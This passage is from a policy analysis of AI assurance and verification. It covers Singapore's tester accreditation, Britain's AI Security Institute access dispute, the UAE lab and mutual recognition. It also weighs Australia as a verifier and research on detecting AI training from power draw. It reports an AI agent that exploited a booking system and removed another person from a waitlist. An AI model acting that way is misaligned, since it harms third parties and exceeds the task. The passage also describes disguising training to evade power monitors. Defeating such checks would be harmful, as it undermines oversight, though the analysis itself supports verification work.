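The foundation could check competence more directly by giving every applicant the same product with known faults, much as accreditors of medical laboratories send out samples with known contents. Suppose the product has 20 planted faults and a firm must find at least 15 to pass. A firm with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a 50% chance about 2%. The foundation could repeat the test with new faults at each annual renewal.

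On the day it named the five firms, Singapore also released a starter kit for testing AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA and the foundation consulted more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The kit tells testers to examine each step an agent takes as well as the result. In one incident Ng described, an agent that was asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got into the class could have missed the problem.

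### Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test the most advanced models, ideally before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing. They also report that several other countries' institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

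AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report of 24 September 2026 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

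Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying it was available only to certain American organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request reportedly also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, so its access seems to have resumed in practice.

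Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. American developers still don't have to provide access, but they can share models early without running afoul of the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

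The American reason was understandable. If a new model is very good at breaking into computers, a government will want to protect its own systems before more people get access. But a delay of a few weeks can leave an outside tester with no chance to examine the model before release. AISI could test the public version of Opus 5.5 afterwards, but any fault it found would already have reached customers.

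The episode also exposed a conflict of interest that rules about fees would not cover. The British government funds AISI, so it doesn't have to please a paying client, but it does need the goodwill of developers and of a foreign government that can pressure them. There is no evidence that this has softened AISI's findings, but METR described the same kind of pressure in its work with AI companies.

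According to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on security risks from advanced AI, and Britain is relying on private firms to assess most other systems. AISI would not test a hospital's triage chatbot, for example.

### Why Britain started with assessors' skills

DSIT estimates in its roadmap that 524 companies in Britain sell AI assurance, its term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. DSIT says the quality of their services is unclear, and that no existing certificate of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It also cites research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

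DSIT considered three ways to raise quality, and left the certification of AI products outside the scope of its work:

| Option | What would receive approval | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual assessor | Buyers can recognise qualified staff | Few suitable courses exist, and the profession's boundaries are unclear |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' services become more consistent | It is slow and costly, and good practice is still changing |
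| Accreditation | An assessment firm | Firms gain credibility and access to foreign markets | Too few technical standards exist |

DSIT chose to start with individual assessors. It argued that certifying methods now might suggest that experts agree on them when they do not, and could make it harder for firms to update their methods. For comparison, DSIT cites a survey on the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for cybersecurity products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the cost.

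These are good reasons not to certify methods too early, but they also count against certifying people. An examiner can't judge whether an AI assessor is competent without some idea of what a competent assessment looks like. DSIT partly accepts this, saying that it may be premature to create a regulated professional body immediately.

Evidence from other industries gives modest support to the idea that assessors' skills matter. Better-trained auditors reported more violations in clothing and electronics factories. But Gujarat's auditors had technical qualifications, and many still reported false readings. Training can help assessors recognise a bad test, but it does not remove the financial incentive to use one.

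Singapore dealt with the shortage of standards by accrediting firms for narrow services, judging them against guidelines it can revise, and making them reapply every year. This is quicker than waiting for international standards, but it makes it easier to set the criteria too low. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar approach for Britain, in which AISI would help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS would approve the firms that meet them. AISI would first need a wider mandate.

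Accreditation has advanced in Britain despite DSIT's caution. UKAS says its work on accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 supports the roadmap, and BSI obtained that accreditation two months after the roadmap was published. This accreditation improves the checks on people who audit how companies manage AI, but not on people who test chatbots for errors.

DSIT also found that assessors often can't get the information they need, because companies worry about trade secrets and some don't keep good records. One solution it considers is a secure environment where an assessor can examine a system without taking a copy, which AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried. This may help more than a new qualification would, because even an excellent assessor can't find faults in a system they aren't allowed to examine.

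### The British consortium

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to carry out part of the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium, which will initially run for one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's main tasks: a voluntary code of ethics for assessors, a framework of the skills they need, and a map of the information they should be able to see.

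The other founding organisations are BSI, UKAS, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and the National Physical Laboratory, alongside two independent experts. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) adds that the trade association leads a separate group of industry advisers. These organisations know the subject well, but some have a stake in the outcome. BSI sells AI assessments, for example, and professional bodies could sell the qualifications that follow. The code of ethics could address conflicts of interest among assessors, but signing it will be voluntary.

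The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's authority on measurement, may prove to be the most important member. It is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement. If it could develop agreed ways to measure robustness or bias, two competent assessors would be less likely to reach different verdicts on the same chatbot.

The roadmap also proposed an £11 million fund for new assessment methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, welcomes the plan in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). It notes that accountants' existing assurance standards could apply to AI, though people disagree about whether those standards are enough.

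British officials often measure success by the size of the AI assurance market. DSIT valued it at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thinks it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, while techUK speaks of sixfold growth over a decade. Such growth would benefit assessment firms, but it wouldn't show that AI had become more reliable. TRUSTe's privacy seal also grew quickly, and the sites that joined later were worse than the first ones.

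### A national mark in the UAE

The UAE's Cyber Security Council has launched a National AI Test and Validation Lab, according to *The UAE Just Launched One of the World’s First National AI Certification*, an article by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy compliance services. The lab will examine models, applications and agents, and those that pass will receive a national certification mark.

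The tests cover security weaknesses, leaks of private data, tampering with a model or its components, the behaviour of agents when they use other software, and compliance with UAE rules. A triage chatbot could resist every attack and leak no private data but still give poor medical advice. If patients take the mark as a general sign of quality, as shoppers did with the WebTrust seal, they will trust that advice even though the lab may not have tested it.

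The council developed the lab with two companies, Cisco and Open Innovation AI. If either submits its own product, somebody else should assess it. Captain Compliance does not report a pass mark, a price or the number of certified systems, so it is too early to judge how strict the lab is.

The schemes differ mainly in what they examine and what outsiders can learn:

| Scheme | What it examines | Voluntary? | Who pays | What becomes public |
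|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify toolkit, Singapore | A company's own AI system | Yes | The company does its own testing | Whatever the company chooses |
| Assurance sandbox, Singapore | A finished AI product | Yes | The company, if the tester charges; a partial subsidy was planned | Methods and lessons, but not results |
| Tester accreditation, Singapore | A testing firm | Yes | The foundation charges no fee | Names of accredited firms |
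| AISI, Britain | Advanced models | Yes | The British government | Selected findings |
| National lab, UAE | Models, applications and agents | Not stated | Not stated | A mark for systems that pass |

### Whether AI has become more reliable

These programmes have produced software, guidelines, case studies and a list of accredited firms. AISI has also found faults, and Singapore's testers may well have too. But no programme has published a measurement showing that its work made AI systems more reliable. That doesn't mean they have failed. Singapore's accreditation scheme, for example, is less than two months old, so it would have little to show by now even if it were very good.

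Singapore could measure the sandbox's effect without revealing any company's results. Each tester could run a second test on new cases a few months after the first and tell the foundation only whether the product's error rate had gone up or down. If testing made no difference and products were equally likely to get better or worse, the chance that 20 or more of 30 products improved would be about 5%.

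Products often improve even without a test, because companies keep working on them. To account for this, the foundation could test randomly chosen companies immediately and the rest three months later, then compare the two groups' error rates before the second group gets its results. The foundation would probably need several rounds, because with only 15 products in each group it could detect only a large effect.

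AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities, and it could provide useful evidence even more easily by publishing how many the developer fixed before release, how many after, and how many remain. Where the details would help an attacker, the totals would be enough.

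## Whether one country could verify AI for others

Suppose an accredited firm in Singapore has tested the triage chatbot, and the vendor wants to sell it to a hospital in Japan. The Japanese authorities could repeat the tests or accept Singapore's result. If many countries accepted such results, Singapore would in effect be verifying AI products for them.

A country could also check whether other states are keeping an agreement about AI, such as a limit on the computing power used to train new models. This is much harder than examining a vendor's product. A vendor wants the examination because approval opens a market, and a buyer who doubts the examiner can choose another product. But a state that is breaking an agreement wants to keep inspectors away, and its rivals can't avoid the risk by switching to something else.

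In either role, a verifier has to meet five conditions:

- Access: it can examine whatever it is judging.
- Competence: it can recognise a fault or a violation.
- Independence: it gains nothing from one verdict over another.
- Acceptance: other countries act on its findings.
- Consequences: the vendor or state that fails loses something.

### How a test result gains acceptance abroad

Japan and Singapore first need a shared standard, so that a pass means the same thing in both countries. An accredited laboratory then tests the product, and peer review among accreditation bodies gives Japan some reason to believe that Singapore's accreditation body is strict. Finally, the two countries sign a mutual recognition agreement to accept each other's results. Without that agreement, the vendor may have to pay for the same test twice.

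The International Electrotechnical Commission organises peer reviews among the bodies that assess products under its schemes, and does not let participating countries repeat the tests, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). This prevents a government from using extra tests to keep out foreign goods.

Singapore already has agreements of this kind for the cybersecurity of home devices such as cameras and door locks. Its labels carry one to four asterisks, for Levels 1 to 4. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*, Level 1 covers basic precautions, such as avoiding default passwords, and Level 2 covers every mandatory requirement of a European standard, ETSI EN 303 645. For Level 3, a laboratory also scans the device's software for known weaknesses, and for Level 4, it tries to break into the device.

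Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* sets out what each partner accepts:

| Partner | What a Singapore label achieves there | What the partner's approval achieves in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Level 2 or above meets the German label's requirements | Counts as Level 2 |
| South Korea | Level 3 or above counts as a Basic certificate | A Basic certificate or above counts as Level 3 |
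| United Kingdom | Any level counts as compliance with the product security law | Simpler application for Level 1 |
| Japan | Any level allows a simpler application for the basic label | Simpler application for Level 1 |

The British arrangement, which took effect in January 2026, is especially useful to manufacturers because a Singapore label satisfies a legal requirement in Britain. The Japanese arrangement, which began in June, is more limited. A device with a Singapore label still needs extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements, because Singapore's Level 1 covers them partly or not at all. Most devices with a Japanese label need extra evidence on only one requirement to get Singapore's.

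Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to the product. Finland stopped accepting Singapore's labels in August 2025 because it closed its own scheme.

A manufacturer cannot use a label it got through one country's recognition of another's certificate to get a label in a third country. For example, if it gets a Singapore label with a Korean certificate, it may not use that label to apply for a German one. This rule is sensible because small gaps between schemes could otherwise add up, but it means that every pair of countries needs its own agreement unless they all join a single arrangement. Ten countries would need 45 separate agreements, and 20 would need 190.

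### Why a mapping is not recognition

Singapore's mapping of AI Verify to the NIST risk framework lists which parts of the two correspond, but it doesn't commit any American authority to accept a result from Singapore.

The agreement with Japan goes further than a mapping of the two countries' device labels, which would only have identified the nine gaps. It also commits Japan to a simpler application for devices that Singapore has labelled. Another country has less to accept from AI Verify, because companies use the toolkit to test themselves. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance and has no pass mark for a Singapore result to match.

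Accreditation is probably the easier part of the chain to extend to AI. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, see the existing international accreditation networks as a basis for mutual recognition, although these would have to adapt to AI. A shared standard is harder to establish. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the European Union has binding, economy-wide AI rules in all four of the areas it studied. The jurisdictions regulate similar subjects but differ in almost everything else.

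Even if countries share a standard, a chatbot that handles English descriptions of a heart attack may fail on Japanese ones. Japan could reasonably accept Singapore's tests of the underlying software and still ask for several thousand new test cases in Japanese.

Where results do carry over, recognition could save a lot of work. Grading 2,995 emergency cases takes physicians about 250 hours, so ten countries that each repeated the test would use 2,500. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) argues that independent evaluation is far more valuable when countries' systems work together. (Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations, so it has a stake in the idea.)

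If countries accept one another's AI certificates, a vendor can shop for a lenient country. Suppose ten countries do so, and each country's assessor passes 20% of unsound chatbots. If the verdicts are independent, a vendor that submits an unsound chatbot to all ten and can hide its failures has an 89% chance of passing at least once. The chance would be lower if the assessors used similar tests, but still well above 20% unless they nearly always agreed. A shared register of failed applications would solve much of this problem, and countries should set one up before they accept one another's certificates.

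### The case for Australia

*AI needs trust*, an article dated 28 September 2026 from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes that Australia become a leader in verifying AI agreements. It argues that no company or country in the AI race wants to slow down alone, so a slowdown requires an international agreement, and that signatories who can't check on one another will assume the worst and cheat.

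The article's main argument for Australia is that it has no leading AI developers. A country that has them might be lenient with its own companies, or use inspections to learn how foreign rivals build their models. Australia has no leading developer to protect and no advanced programme that could use what its inspectors learned.

Australia's lack of local developers removes an important conflict of interest, but the country has others. The article concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust its neutrality equally because of Australia's alliance with the United States. It therefore recommends Australia as a credible contributor to a multilateral body. This role is much easier to defend than that of the world's verifier, but it also makes the lack of local developers less important, since a multilateral body can balance its members' interests against one another.

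Another argument comes from Australia's role in nuclear arms control. In 1996, when a single state could block negotiations on the nuclear test ban treaty, Australia took the draft directly to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the facilities that monitor for nuclear tests, the third most of any country.

The diplomacy is a good precedent for a country that wants to help write an AI agreement, but the monitoring stations are a weaker one. A nuclear explosion sends vibrations, sound or radioactive particles across borders, so a station in the Australian desert can detect a test without the tester's permission. A training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia produces nothing that such a station could pick up. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that methods that don't need the other state's cooperation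 are of limited use for checking computation. Australia was also a valuable host because its stations cover oceans and Antarctic regions where there are few alternative sites, but this geographical advantage doesn't apply to data centres.

Australia has expertise in verification. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office oversees the country's nuclear and chemical obligations and works with universities on new verification techniques. The Lowy Institute suggests that officials already know how to run a verification programme, but doesn't suggest that this office should inspect AI.

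Australia's AI expertise is newer and smaller. Its AI Safety Institute became operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. The institute has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years, or about 7.5 million a year. If a skilled assessor costs 500,000 dollars a year, the whole budget would pay for about 15, who would also have other work. Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, describes the institute's job as spotting AI risks, deciding which existing agency should handle each one and giving those agencies technical help. The institute has no explicit mandate for verification.

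The article's best argument may be that Australia has working facilities in which to test verification methods. It hosts 160 data centres, with 90 more in development. The article recommends that the government fund a research programme and support voluntary pilots in which data centres install monitoring equipment. This work would be useful even if China never accepted an Australian inspector, because other countries could test the methods for themselves.

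### Detecting AI training from its power use

The Lowy Institute suggests power monitoring as one method to develop. It points to early results from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), which tested whether an outsider could tell what an AI chip was doing from the electricity it drew.

Researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip was training one of 17 language models, running one of them (inference), or doing one of 25 other things, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. A classifier first labeled the work as AI or non-AI, then labeled the AI work as training or inference.

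Training follows a recognisable cycle. The chip runs the model forwards on some text, works backwards to find out how to improve it, and then updates the model's parameters. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power, and the probe detects the dip. Inference has only the forward pass.

The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 55% for guessing "training" every time. Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed the training considerably. Once they had trained the classifier on other disguises, it caught most of these attempts, but it often missed one kind until they added a special rule.

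These results are promising, but the experiment used a single chip and fairly small models, while developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips. The inference recordings covered only the model reading text, not the word-by-word writing that takes up much of a chatbot's running time. A real data centre would also produce patterns the classifier had not been trained on.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether AI training can be detected from a datacentre's total power use. In a big training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The whole building's power use rises and falls with this cycle, so a much slower meter on the main supply could detect it. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in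 1% of cases. Operators who disguised the training could often escape a five-minute check but were usually caught over a day.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so the 96% depends on how realistic their simulation is. The meter identifies training by its regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger a false detection.

False alarms could be a serious diplomatic problem. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false alarm rate for each period would produce about three false alarms a day at each data centre, or about 460 across Australia's 160. Kimpson and colleagues used a much stricter rate of 0.1% over a full day's data, but that would still mean about 58 false alarms a year across 160 honest data centres. Inspectors would need another way to check each alarm before anyone accused a government of cheating.

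The Lowy Institute's example, a hypothetical cap on the *amount* of computing that goes into a new model, would require measuring that amount, but the probe identifies only the *type* of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone place only a weak limit on the amount. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. When the verifier had additional advantages, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the possible hidden share fell to about 6%.

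Inspectors would therefore need to combine power readings with other evidence, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe to require physical access to the building and probably continuous monitoring on site. A power meter can't reveal an undeclared data centre or show whether the model being trained is dangerous.

Estimates of when verification could work vary widely. Harack and colleagues think states could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert opinions on building checks into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

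### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose that states create an International AI Organization to certify *jurisdictions* (countries or other areas with their own laws), instead of having a single country act as the verifier. Each national regulator would still oversee the companies in its territory. The international body would check whether each country's laws meet an agreed minimum and whether its regulator can enforce them.

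The model is civil aviation, where a United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency can't punish anyone, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from America if that country's oversight falls short of the international standards. The threat of losing a large market gives governments a strong reason to comply.

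Another model comes from finance, where the Financial Action Task Force examines whether countries have laws against money laundering and uses 11 defined outcomes to judge whether those laws work in practice. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. An AI body would also need to check whether laws work in practice, because an inspector who read only New York City's law on hiring tools would not have noticed how weakly the city enforced it.

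For AI, the penalty would be a loss of trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. Countries might have to adopt these bans to get certified. Trager and colleagues argue that this would make enforcement the default, whereas states normally have to find the political will to punish each violation.

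The arrangement also protects secrets. An international inspector who studied the most advanced models closely enough to judge their safety could learn how to build them. If national regulators do that work, the secrets stay in the country. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the international body to examine its companies directly.

This secrecy would leave the United States and China each judging its own leading developers, which is the conflict of interest that the Lowy Institute wants to avoid. The international body would check the regulator rather than the model, much as an accreditation body checks an assessor. If a national regulator overlooked a dangerous model to help a domestic company, the international body might never know.

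The trade penalty also seems unlikely to work against the countries that matter most. Many countries could afford to ban AI products from a small state, but very few could do without both American and Chinese AI. Trager and colleagues themselves warn that the agreement could weaken or end if a few key markets left. The proposal also excludes military AI, so even a certified country could train a dangerous model for its armed forces.

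### How the three approaches compare

| Condition | Singapore's device labels | Australia checking an AI agreement | An international body certifying countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good, because manufacturers apply | Poor without permission from the states it checks | Good for laws and regulators, indirect for AI models |
| Competence | Established for devices, still developing for AI | Strong on nuclear treaties, limited on AI | Would have to recruit or borrow experts |
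| Independence | Fair, though Singapore also wants to promote the market | No leading developers, but a close US ally | National regulators may favour their own companies |
| Acceptance | Four countries for devices; none yet for AI tests | China is unlikely to accept it alone | Wide, if the largest markets join |
| Consequences | No label, so no easier entry abroad | None of its own | Loss of trade, though hard to impose on large states |

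Singapore comes closest to meeting all five, but only for devices and for an easier task. Its experience suggests that one country can verify products for others once the countries agree on what to test. The Australian plan and the international body both depend on cooperation from the states they would check.

Consequences are the easiest condition to forget because most technical research is about detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies three parts of an AI agreement: rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical checks. Power monitoring helps only with the technical checks. Even if Australia proved that a large country had broken a computing limit, that country could carry on unless other states were ready to act.

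### Is it better to be impartial or well informed?

A verifier must be impartial, because nobody will accept an agreement if they expect the inspector to overlook its allies' violations or steal their designs. Some people therefore favour a country without leading AI developers. The objection is that such a country often lacks both the skill to examine the most advanced AI and the power to demand access to it.

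A well-informed but biased verifier can report more violations than an impartial one that knows less. For example, a verifier that detected 80% of violations but concealed a quarter of those to protect its own companies would report 60% of all violations. An impartial verifier that detected only 30% and reported everything it found would report half as many. The biased verifier would have to conceal more than 62.5% of its findings before the impartial one reported more.

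But this assumes that people believe both verifiers equally. If China dismisses everything an American inspector reports, the higher detection rate is of little use for an agreement with China. The violations that the biased verifier conceals may also be the most serious ones. A verifier therefore has to be impartial, but impartiality can't make up for poor access.

A country without leading developers may not stay impartial, either. It needs access to foreign models, and the foreign government can take that access away, as Britain's AI Security Institute discovered. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia should negotiate access with the US government and with American AI developers and data centre companies. It says Australia's assets, including its ability to assess AI, don't yet give it enough leverage. If Australia follows this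 advice, it will know more about American AI, but China will have even less reason to consider Australia neutral.

A shortage of skilled inspectors is easier to fix than a lack of access. A country can train inspectors or hire them from abroad, and a multilateral body can recruit from all its members. It can also put experts from rival states on the same team, so that each watches for favouritism by the others. However, those experts may be looking for secrets as well as violations.

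The UN Scientific Advisory Board says it may be hard to find any third party that every side trusts, which is one reason for interest in technical methods that rely less on an auditor. It suggests, among other things, a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together. A state could run an agreed test there on a rival's model and receive only the result. Harack and colleagues also include such a data centre in one of their schemes.

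Australia or Singapore could host such a centre and leave the parties to inspect the hardware and code themselves. The parties would then need to trust the host mainly to keep the building secure and not to seize it. That is still a lot of trust to place in a country allied with one side, but far less than its rivals would need to accept its verdicts.
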